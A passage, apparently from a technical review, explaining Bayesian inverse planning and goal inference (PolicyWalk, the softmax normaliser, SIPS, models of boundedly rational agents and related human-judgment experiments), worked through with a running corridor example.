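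No formula gives the resulting posterior directly, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it by taking a random walk through the possible rewards:

1. Pick a random reward list from a grid of possibilities, and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random.
3. Work out the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards. If some action now beats the policy's own choice in any state, update the policy. A few steps of planning are usually enough, since a small change in reward seldom changes the best policy much.
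4. Move to the new rewards with probability min(1, posterior of the new rewards / posterior of the old ones). Otherwise stay.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A long enough walk spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that were competent but not optimal. It recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

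They report the average of the sampled rewards and prove that the best policy for this average has the lowest expected loss over the posterior. Choi and Kim show that it can still be the wrong policy. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The optimal agent always uses the first action. But the best policy for the average reward uses the second action at the left end, because the average includes many rewards that fit the behaviour badly. The single most probable reward gives the correct policy. The two results are consistent because a policy can have the lowest expected loss over the posterior and still be wrong for the true reward.

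The main expense is planning, which the sampler may have to repeat thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the calculation round. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and recovers the rewards from them:

The reward for taking action a in state s is R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over actions a′.

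That takes some arithmetic but no planning. The sampler computes the prior from the rewards and the likelihood from the Q-values, and it scales better than PolicyWalk.

### The normaliser

The normaliser Z(s, R) does not cancel in Bayes' rule, though it is easy to overlook because many constants do. It is a sum over Q-values, which depend on the reward, so each reward hypothesis has its own normaliser in each state.

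In the corridor, cell 0 is equally far from both goals, so the normaliser Z is the same under each. At cell −1, Z is 0.203 under A and 0.028 under B. Suppose the agent walks left, left, right, and an observer forgets to divide by Z, scoring each action by exp(β × Q) alone, with β = 1.

| Step | Q-value under A | Q-value under B | Effect on the odds for A, with the normaliser | Effect without it |
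|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from 0 | −3 | −5 | × 7.4 | × 7.4 |
| Left from −1 | −2 | −6 | × 7.4 | × 54.6 |
| Right from −2 | −3 | −5 | ÷ 7.4 | × 7.4 |

With the normaliser, the probability of A ends at 0.881. Without it, the probability ends at 0.9997, and the step away from A counts as evidence for A. This is because the exponent alone gives a higher score to a hypothesis under which the agent is in a good position, whether or not its action was good.

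When the hypotheses are whole reward functions, the error can be worse. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, a reward of 1 in every state gives every action the highest possible Q-value. Under a uniform prior, no other reward function can score higher, whatever the agent did. Yet this reward makes all actions equally good, so it explains nothing about the agent's behaviour.

The formulas in Ramachandran and Amir make this mistake easy to make. They start with a separate Z for each observation, then combine these into a single constant. Ramachandran and Amir note that their sampler needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, but a factor cancels from that ratio only if it is the same at both points. Their proof that PolicyWalk converges quickly under a uniform prior also uses the exponent without the normaliser. Choi and Kim write out the sum in the denominator, as do Bajgar and colleagues.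 When there are few actions, including the sum takes almost no extra computation, because PolicyWalk has already computed every Q-value it needs.

The normalising sum is hard to compute for a robot arm because it includes every path the arm could have taken. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) shows what happens if the robot leaves the sum out, using an example in which a person demonstrates the angle at which a robot should hold a cup. If the person wants the cup horizontal, even a perfect demonstration has a reward of −5. If the person wants it vertical, the same horizontal demonstration has a reward of about −1.6, which is poor for that goal but still higher than −5. As β grows, a robot that ignores the normaliser always concludes that the person wants the cup vertical.

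Hoegerman and Losey compare several ways to account for the normaliser, Z. The robot can estimate Z from random paths, which works better when β is low, or from the best path alone, which works better when β is high. They recommend a third method, double Metropolis–Hastings. For each new reward the sampler proposes, it simulates a demonstration under that reward and uses it to cancel the normalisers. In three simulated tasks with 100 simulated teachers each, this method had the smallest errors and ignoring the normaliser had the largest. On the cup example, it took 20% longer than the other approximations.

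### When the observer sees only positions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the softmax policy to update on one step at a time. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, restate their rule. If the observer's belief in type θ is b(θ), and the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(a | s, θ) × T(s, a, s′ | θ), with π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a | θ)).

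The transition probability stays in the formula because a type may describe what the agent can do as well as what it wants.

Miura and Zilberstein apply the rule to a maze with two possible goals, in which the agent has nine actions and may veer off course. At β = 1, the probability of going south from the start is about 0.08 under goal A and 0.05 under goal B. An agent acting at random would go south with probability 0.11, so south is a poor move for either goal. Seeing the agent go south still raises the probability of goal A from 0.5 to about 0.6, because south is an even worse move for goal B.

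For an observer who sees only positions, the rule sums over the possible actions:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × Σ π(a | s, θ) × T(s, a, s′ | θ).

Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, so that when the agent tries to step left or right, it goes the opposite way with probability 0.1. On an endless line the gaps between the Q-values happen to stay at 1 and 2, so at β = 1 the probabilities of attempting each action don't change. An agent heading for A moves left with probability 0.9 × 0.665 + 0.1 × 0.090 = 0.608, and one heading for B moves left with probability 0.9 × 0.090 + 0.1 × 0.665 = 0.148. One move left now raises the probability of A to 0.805. An observer who could see the attempted action would still reach 0.881.

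### Scoring whole plans

Ramírez and Geffner do without a probability for each step. For each goal G, their 2010 method asks a planning program for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that avoids them. The likelihood depends on the difference between the two costs:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of avoiding O − cost of including O))).

This is a softmax over two options, plans that include the observed actions and plans that don't. The observer only has to run an ordinary planner twice per goal, and the method works even if some of the agent's actions are missing from the record.

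Suppose the observer sees the agent step left once in the corridor. The agent can't get from cell 0 to A without stepping left, so the cost of avoiding that action is infinite and the likelihood under A is 1. For goal B, the lowest-cost plan with a step left has cost 5, and the lowest-cost plan without one has cost 3. At β = 1 the likelihood under B is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119. The posterior for A is 1/1.119, about 0.894, close to the 0.881 from the softmax policy.

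The answer depends on what counts as avoiding the observation. If the observer specifies that the step left came first, an agent heading for A can avoid it by standing still for one turn, which raises the total cost from 3 to 4. The likelihood under A then falls to 0.731 and the posterior to 0.860.

The method also compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many other plans there are. *Planning as Goal Recognition* describes a model that counts them. It weights each known plan for a goal by how much the agent would favour it. The likelihood of the observed actions is then the share of the total weight that belongs to plans beginning with those actions. If all plans have equal weight, an opening shared by many successful plans has a higher likelihood than an opening that leads to only one. The result therefore depends on which plans the observer has listed.

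### Counting the same action twice

Suppose the observer of the corridor lists "right" as two actions, one for a step that begins with the left foot and one for a step that begins with the right. The agent hasn't changed, but at β = 1 the probability of stepping left falls from 0.665 to 0.610 under goal A, and from 0.090 to 0.054 under goal B. The drop is proportionally greater under B because the duplicated action is B's best. One step left now raises the probability of A to 0.919 instead of 0.881.

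The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and it later became known as the red bus/blue bus problem. Independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that a traveller who is equally happy to go by car or by bus will become more likely to take the bus if the bus company paints half its buses another colour, although the colour should make no difference. Pitis gives a version in which a language model might produce 11 equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of each other. A softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%.

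Bobu and colleagues argue that the problem is unavoidable when the options are paths through space, because every path has countless near-copies and some regions contain more of them than others. A robot using the softmax model learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many similar alternatives and too much from one that has few.

Their reply is a model called LESS, which divides each path's weight by the total similarity between that path and all the available paths:

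p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / (total similarity of ξ to all paths, including itself).

In the corridor, setting the similarity to 1 between the two copies of "right" and to 0 between different actions halves each copy's weight, which returns the posterior to 0.881. Near-copies get a smaller reduction.

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one path on each side, 47.5% went left. When two more paths are added on the right, a softmax predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left. This is strong evidence against the softmax and somewhat weaker evidence for LESS, since only 37 people saw the larger set and a few of them may have been drawn to the extra options.

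The evidence on inference is more mixed. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when it had also generated the demonstrations, which is little help in choosing a model to use with people. Bobu and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 12 people on a real robot arm, and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. In a task where the arm had to keep coffee away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the softmax from a single demonstration when the sample held 10 to 100 paths, but had no advantage at 300. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the softmax was more consistent.

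Pitis describes another remedy, the nested logit, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within that group. Both remedies require someone to decide which actions are similar. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the person may see distinctions that the robot's features leave out.

### Choosing β

Many observers simply pick a value for β. Hoegerman and Losey ran trial simulations and found that teachers acted almost at random when β was below 5 and always chose the best path when it was above 25. They used those two values, which apply only to their reward scale, to represent noisy and consistent teachers.

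An observer who has records of agents with known goals can fit β instead. Suppose that in 100 recorded steps between the two goals in the corridor, agents step towards their goal 80 times, stay put 15 times and step away 5 times. The value of β that makes these records most probable is about 1.51. With that value, the softmax predicts 79, 17 and 4. The fit isn't exact because β is a single parameter covering both kinds of mistake. One step left would raise the probability of A to 0.954 with the fitted β, or to 0.941 with the recorded frequencies used directly.

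Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, did this on a larger scale for a system that helps people steer a cursor or a robot arm. They searched for the settings that best fitted 1,968 cursor trajectories with known targets, and got β = 10. Their β multiplies a cost instead of a Q-value. The cost is 0.7 times the angle, in radians, between the person's input and the direct line to the target, plus 0.3 times the relative error in the input's strength. An input of the right strength that points 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off the line has half the weight of a perfect one, and one at a right angle to the line has about a 60,000th.

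Farhadi and colleagues tested the system on 194 held-out trajectories. It identified the target in 74.6% of cases when the cursor had covered a quarter of its path, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters. The choice of β accounts for only part of this accuracy, because the researchers also smoothed the probabilities over time and adjusted them on a separate set of data.

Using a single β also assumes that everyone is equally reliable all the time. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person their own β and estimates it from their stated preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes those preferences most probable. An observer can separate β from the strength of a person's preferences only if something fixes the reward scale, such as a payoff of known size.

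*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β change from one judgment to the next. When people compare pairs of language model outputs, it lowers β for the comparisons that cognitive biases are likely to distort, so those answers have less influence on the inferred reward. In the corridor, an observer could similarly lower β for steps the agent takes in the dark. At β = 0.5, a step left would raise the probability of A to only 0.731.

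## Agents that plan imperfectly, and tests against human judgments

A softmax agent works out the best plan for its goal and then departs from it at random. Many real mistakes happen during planning, when the agent fails to find the best plan. For example, someone who leaves home without their keys didn't think far enough ahead, and every step they take to the bus stop follows from that one oversight.

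A locked door in the corridor shows why the source of a mistake matters. Suppose the door is between cells −2 and −3, and the key is at cell 1, where an agent picks it up by stepping there. An agent that wants A should go right for the key before going left. Instead, this agent steps left twice, reaches the locked door and turns back.

Most people would guess that the agent wants A, but for an observer using the softmax policy, the posterior stays at 0.5 until the agent has picked up the key and moved on, whatever the value of β. Before the agent has the key, stepping right is the best move under both goals, staying put is worse by 1, and stepping left, where the door doesn't block it, is worse by 2, so every action is as probable under A as under B.

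### Searching a little, then acting

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaced the softmax agent with one that plans in short stretches. The agent searches until its search budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The budget is the number of states the agent can examine. Each search draws a new budget at random from a negative binomial distribution, which makes very short and very long searches rare. In the main tests the average was 38 states. The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s that it could examine next, the agent adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough guess of the cost that remains, h(s, g):

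f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g).

It then picks s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/λ), where a higher λ makes the search more random. Once the agent has a plan, it follows the plan exactly.

The guess h can make the agent short-sighted. Suppose h is the distance to the goal, ignoring doors. For an agent at cell 0 that wants A, cell −1 has f = 1 + 2 = 3 and cell 1 has f = 1 + 4 = 5, so the agent usually searches left first. If its budget runs out when the search reaches the door, it walks to the door, although it would have found the key with a larger budget.

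### One update, step by step

The observer now has to consider the plans an agent might have formed as well as its goals, and there are far too many possible plans to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), handles this with a particle filter. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each with a goal, a partial plan and a weight. The total weight of the particles with goal A is the estimated posterior probability of A.

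Suppose the observer of the locked corridor starts with ten particles for each goal and runs the noisy planner once for each particle. Suppose also that seven of the ten searches for A stop at the door and three find the key, and that one of the ten searches for B goes the wrong way.

| Particles | Goal | Plan | Predicted next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | Left, left | −1 |
| 3 | A | Right to the key, then left four times | 1 |
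| 9 | B | Right three times | 1 |
| 1 | B | Left | −1 |

The agent steps left, and the observer updates:

1. Move each particle forward by the next action in its plan. Eight particles are now at −1 and twelve are at 1.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability of the observed position given the predicted one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for a small error in the observer's reading, with a standard deviation of 0.25 cells. The twelve particles at cell 1 keep some weight, but about 80 trillion times less than the others.
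3. Divide the weights by their total. Seven of the eight particles that still matter have goal A, so the posterior for A is 0.875.
4. Check how many particles carry real weight. If the share falls below a quarter, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, which drops the worst guesses and copies the best. Here the share is 8/20, so the observer keeps the old set.
5. Extend any plan that has run out. The seven particles for A already have a second step. Only B's remaining particle needs a new search, from cell −1.

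Suppose this search sends it right. When the agent steps left again, the particle loses its weight and the posterior for A rises to almost 1. An exact calculation would give 0.986 if every search for B had a 1 in 10 chance of going left. The estimate is too high because it depends on a single random search for B, and more particles would reduce the error.

The agent then turns back. Goal A loses nothing, because an agent at the locked door has to replan and can only go right.

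Step 5 saves most of the computing time, since the observer plans only for the particles that need it, whereas a softmax observer has to solve the whole problem for every goal before it can start. But discarding particles can eliminate a goal that later looks likely. SIPS can bring such goals back with an optional step called rejuvenation. This step proposes goals near the agent's current position and new plans from around the point where a particle's prediction went wrong.

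### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four kinds of problem: a taxi delivering a passenger; a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which each key opens only one door; lettered blocks that spell words; and attacks on a computer network. They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning using a softmax policy. On the three problems with 100,000 states or more, the standard calculation of the Q-values often failed to converge, so they added an "oracle" version that concentrates on the states along the agents' paths. It needs those paths in advance, so it can't infer goals while an agent is still acting. They also compared SIPS with an adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method.

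The next table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path. In each cell, the first number is for optimal paths and the second for non-optimal ones.

| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL | Cost-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
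| Block Words (5) | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The average running times, in seconds per observed step, were:

| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL | Cost-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3.1 / 2.3 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 6.7 / 7.7 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.84 / 0.87 | 181 / 133 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 3.2 / 3.1 |
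| Block Words | 3.6 / 4.4 | 70 / 61 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 26 / 39 |
| Intrusion Detection | 30 / 27 | 1,130 / 1,040 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 374 / 330 |

SIPS has the advantage in speed, but the cost-based method was usually the most accurate. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on two problems because its planning hadn't converged, and it did much better when given the paths in advance. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether softmax is a good model of agents. The timings are not strictly comparable, since the methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages. The number of states each method visited is a fairer measure. In the gem maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states, compared with 250,000 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. The accuracy comparison also somewhat favored SIPS, because its own model of the agent generated the non-optimal paths.

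Neither table measures how well the methods handle failure, since most of these problems don't allow an agent to get permanently stuck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate such failures only with worked examples from the gem maze. In one, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on the first of two doors and gets stuck. SIPS infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent turns towards that door, and its inference stays the same after the failure. Oracle Bayesian IRL ranks the red gem first. The cost-based method assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so once the agent is stuck, it again assigns equal probabilities to all three gems.

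Part of the softmax observer's error comes from discounting. The Bayesian IRL agents received a reward only at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward is 1 and the goal is three steps away, moving towards it is worth about 0.15 more than moving away from it. At ten steps, the difference is only 0.07. The observer therefore predicts more purposeful movement towards nearby goals, and the red gem was the quickest to reach. The corridor avoids this problem because it has no discounting.

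### Agreeing with people and being right

In these tests the researchers knew each agent's goal, so they could check whether the inference was correct. Most psychological studies of inverse planning instead test whether a model gives the same answers as people. That doesn't establish accuracy, because people may make the same mistakes as the model. A model that is right more often than people could also agree with them poorly. Baker and colleagues point out that people's intuitive physics is simpler than real physics, and that their intuitive model of other people might also be simpler than real behaviour.

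The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have an exact, increasing linear relationship. It ignores differences in level and spread. Suppose people give goal A probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in three scenes, and a model gives it 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The correlation is 1, even though in the first scene people's probability for A is above 0.5 and the model's is below it.

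### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments in which people watched an "alien", a small moving circle, travel through a maze. The first had 16 participants and 99 scenes. Each scene showed three marked goals and a wall that was either solid or had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models, all of which used a softmax policy:

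- In the fixed-goal model, the agent keeps one goal throughout.
- In the changing-goal model, the agent may switch to a new goal after any action.
- In the subgoal model, the agent may visit another place on its way to the final goal.
- In the motion-cue heuristic, only the latest movement counts. Mathematically, this is the changing-goal model with a new goal drawn after every action.

The models give different answers when an agent reverses direction. If it walks left, left, right in the original corridor, with β = 1 and equal priors, the fixed-goal model gives A a probability of 0.881, and the motion-cue heuristic gives it 0.119. If the agent has a 25% chance of drawing a new goal at random after each action, the probability that it currently wants A is about 0.43. The subgoal model also allows that the agent is heading for B via cell −2. This hypothesis explains all three moves, so its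 likelihood is 7.4 times that of a fixed goal at A. But its prior is lower, and how much lower determines which of the two is more probable.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer stretches of the path and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times and predicted its route from a new starting place. Some of the routes took a detour through the same spot each time, which suggested a subgoal. The correlations with people's answers were:

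| Model | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion-cue heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the heuristic did almost as well as the best model, because in most scenes the latest movement pointed to the same goal as the whole path. Scenes in which an alien walked around a wall with a gap in it were more revealing. The gap was the shorter way to B, so walking around the wall suggested that the goal was A. Just past the wall, when the latest movement fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the heuristic rated them about equal. If the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

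The second experiment is weaker evidence for changing goals than its correlations suggest. The fixed-goal and subgoal models each had to give the same answer at every point on a path, so they could not match people's answers when those varied. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that asking about earlier moments may have encouraged people to think of goals as changing. The instructions also mentioned that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

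The third experiment distinguished between the models more clearly. People expected another detour when an alien had gone out of its way to the same spot from different starting places, but not when a wall explained the route. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, and the changing-goal model treated a detour as a temporary change of goal that did not help predict the next journey.

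No one model of goals fitted all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people chose whichever kind of goal best explained what they were watching. As a check, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths. The changing-goal model ranked first for the first two experiments and the subgoal model for the third, the same order as in the human data. But the researchers had designed the paths, so the result doesn't show how often real travellers change their minds.

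### Mistakes in goals, plans and actions

An agent that turns around may also have made a mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the SIPS agent to make three kinds of mistakes. It can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who means to spell "pear" starts spelling "paer". Its limited search can produce a poor plan. It can also carry out a random action instead of the one it planned.

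The number of wrong steps helps distinguish slips from bad plans. Suppose an agent in the original corridor wants B and slips on 5% of its moves, with the two wrong actions equally likely. Suppose also that one search in 100 sends it two cells to the left. The first step left is more likely to be a slip (probability 0.025) than the start of a bad plan (0.01). After two steps left, the probability of two slips is 0.000625, so a bad plan is 16 times more likely.

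Alanqary and colleagues tested the extended model against human judgments in two experiments. In the first, participants watched 16 animations of the gem maze, and the researchers analysed answers from 18 of the 20 people they recruited. Some agents planned well, while others got stuck for good, had to go back for a key, or took a few false steps. The second experiment used animations of lettered blocks, including misspellings, and the researchers analysed answers from 27 of 32 recruits. Participants earned more if they gave the true goal a higher probability.

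The full model correlated with people's average answers at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than the softmax model or any reduced model that lacked one kind of mistake. When an agent in the maze wasted a key on the first door to the red gem, both people and the full model became confident that it wanted the red gem, even though it could no longer get there. The softmax model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without keys. When an agent spelled "paer" with the blocks, the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there than "pear".

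The advantage did not extend to every kind of mistake. In the maze, models that allowed only for slips matched people's judgments slightly better when slips were the only mistakes. With the blocks, other models did slightly better on both bad plans and slips. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that softmax worked on the bad plans there because the agents had to undo only one or two actions, which looks much like random error. Leaving out slips gave the worst results with the blocks for every kind of mistake.

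The best-fitting β for softmax was 0.125 in the maze and 2 with the blocks. With a penalty of 1 per step, a β of 0.125 makes a step towards the goal only about 1.3 times as probable as a step away. Softmax could fit larger mistakes, such as long detours, only with a β so low that agents barely act on their goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a pilot study using ten paths through the gem maze, six of them with serious mistakes. SIPS correlated with people's judgments at 0.89 and oracle Bayesian IRL at 0.51. The sample was tiny, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

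These studies don't show that people consciously sort mistakes into three kinds. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants, 81% in the maze and 70% in the block task had noticed a mistake, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### Bodies, descriptions and relationships

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tests inverse planning in a setting where the agent has a body and the blocks it stacks have weight. Its model, GenEA, accounts for which hand picks up which block and simulates what falls when a block underneath moves. In the model, a plan's probability decreases exponentially with the energy its movements require. Sixty people either saw an agent's first action and judged which of two structures it was building, or saw the finished structure and judged which of two first actions had led to it. The model's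 predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with their answers.

GenEA fitted people's judgments significantly better than simple measures of distance, the vision-language model ChatGPT 5.0 and, most informatively, an otherwise similar planner that doesn't simulate gravity. It also partly predicted how long people took to answer (r = −0.54). They were slower when the two options had similar probabilities.

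Goals can also be inferred from written descriptions of actions. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, asked 46 people to read about a contestant on an obstacle course and rate which trophy she was after. A language model, GPT-3.5, translated the descriptions into formal planning problems, and inverse planning then inferred the contestant's goal. This method predicted people's ratings better than language models that answered directly, though GPT-4 did moderately well on the simpler scenarios. Chen and colleagues used a language model in a similar way, to supply the details of everyday social situations. The model that best fit people's judgments weighed the value of a goal and the physical effort against drawbacks that depend on the relationship.

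### Deciding whom to watch

People also have to decide whether someone is worth watching. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this with a treasure hunt in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*. To pass a barrier, players needed an amulet, but they didn't know which of several wizards had it. Another character often knew. On each turn, a player could either watch that character take one step, which used 1 point, or move, which used 3. Approaching a wizard used 5 points.

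If visiting the wrong wizard would mean four extra moves and one wasted approach, the mistake would cost 17 points. Watching for three turns is a bargain if it reveals the right wizard, but a waste if the other character is after a treasure that needs no amulet. The model therefore infers the character's goal and knowledge, using a softmax policy, and calculates

expected cost of watching = Σ p(h) × (cost of watching under h + cost of finishing afterwards under h),

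where the sum runs over hypotheses h about what the character wants and knows. It watches only if this is lower than the cost of exploring alone.

The researchers recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed data from 298 of them. The first experiment had one knowledgeable character and one treasure, the second had three treasures, the third added another knowledgeable character, and the fourth replaced one of the two with a novice. The model's predictions correlated with the number of turns people spent watching at 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers set the parameters in advance and didn't fit them to the human data, which makes the result more impressive than a similar correlation from a fitted model.

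They also used a concordance coefficient, which, unlike r, falls when a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low. The full model scored 0.89. Three reduced models, which lacked goal inference, the weighing of costs, or both, scored 0.21 or lower. In the fourth experiment, people watched the novice more when the novice was about to test one of only a few wizards, so they didn't simply prefer the expert.

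Participants in these experiments were never asked to name a goal, so the experiments test goal inference only through the choices it guides. People also watched somewhat more than the model predicted. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an earlier version of the game, where people often watched for one or two extra turns. The researchers suggest that people may have kept watching in case the character's last move was a mistake.

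### Do people plan like this?

An observer needs a good model of how people act to infer their goals correctly, and a model that agrees with human judgments isn't necessarily one. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied both how people act and how they judge goals. Their 95 participants first solved puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and then inferred other players' goals on the same maps.

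Nine of the 23 puzzles were impossible. On average, people made about 15 moves before they realized this, so most of them were planning as they went along, as the SIPS agent does. But the researchers' limited-search planner took about 36 moves, so it did not predict well when people would give up.

People also paused longer when planning was harder. At a key step, their pauses averaged 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. When they later judged other players, they relied mainly on actions, but a long pause could affect their answers, especially when the actions were uninformative. In the original corridor, an observer who models the agent's search can treat a longer pause as evidence of a difficult goal, which a softmax observer cannot do.

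Few of the studies check inferred goals against the goals that real people had. Farhadi and colleagues compared the predicted targets of cursor movements with the actual ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a small test on multi-step plans, in which they gave five people 15 tasks in the gem maze and 15 with the lettered blocks, then ran SIPS on their moves. After three quarters of each path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze tasks and 73% of the block tasks, where guessing would have given 33% and 20%. SIPS had the full layout of each puzzle and a short list of goals that always included the right one.

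## When every hypothesis ruled the action out

A planner with a limited search budget can explain many steps that the strict-optimality rule forbids, but building one takes a lot of work. Simpler remedies exist for an update that has reached 0/0, but they give very different answers. The table applies five of them to the walk left, left, right and shows the posterior for goal A when A and B start out equally probable. The last column shows the result if the agent then takes another step left.

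| Remedy | After left, left | After left, left, right | After another step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy with β = 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Best action with probability 0.9, otherwise a uniformly random one | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.999 |
| Strict optimality, plus a random agent with prior 0.1 | 0.976 | 0 (random agent: 1) | 0 (random agent: 1) |
| Strict optimality, plus a small chance that the goal changes | 1 | 0 (B: 1) | 1 |
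| Strict optimality, adding probabilities instead of multiplying them | 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

The answers differ because each remedy makes its own assumption about the step right. The first two treat it as a slip, so the goal is probably still A. If the list of hypotheses includes a random agent, the step proves that the agent never had a goal. If goals can change, it proves that the agent has given up on A. Adding the probabilities gives a tally of two steps for A and one for B. The observer can't tell from three steps which assumption is correct, so they have to choose based on what they know about the agent.

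### Slips that ignore their cost

An agent with uniform noise usually takes the best action and otherwise picks one at random. If ε is the chance of a random pick and N is the number of actions, then, in the form that *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* uses,

P(a) = 1 − ε + ε/N if a is the best action, and ε/N if it is not.

The best action gets the extra ε/N because a random pick can land on it. In the corridor with ε = 0.1, the best action has probability 0.933 and each of the others has 0.033, so a step left multiplies the odds of A over B by 28 and a step right divides them by 28. After left, left, right, the odds are 28 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.966.

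*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* offers two reasons why someone might act this way. Their hand may occasionally slip, or they may deliberately try something at random to find out what it does. In both cases, the chance of a wrong action doesn't depend on how bad it is. Under uniform noise, an agent heading for A is as likely to walk away from it as to stand still, whereas under the softmax policy it is 2.7 times as likely to stand still.

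Alanqary and colleagues draw the random action only from the actions that the agent did not intend. The value of ε that they fitted depended heavily on the rest of the model. In the lettered-block task, a slip rate of 5% best fit people's judgments when the model also allowed for bad plans and confused goals. Removing either of those raised the best-fitting rate to 20%, presumably because slips then had to account for the other mistakes too. In the corridor, their version of the noise would give A a probability of 0.974 at the 5% rate and 0.889 at the 20% rate.

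### Costly mistakes and dead ends

A softmax policy gives every action with a finite Q-value a positive probability, but that probability can be too small to be useful. Suppose a gate at A locks if the agent turns back from cell −2, and reopening it carries a penalty of 98. For an agent that wants A, the Q-value of stepping right from −2 is now 100 lower than that of stepping left. At β = 1, the probability of stepping right is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

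After left, left, right, the softmax observer is almost certain of B. The agent would need to take 48 more steps left to make the odds even again, and the corridor has far fewer cells than that. An observer who assumes uniform noise still gives A a probability of 0.966, because the step right has probability 0.033 no matter how suboptimal it is.

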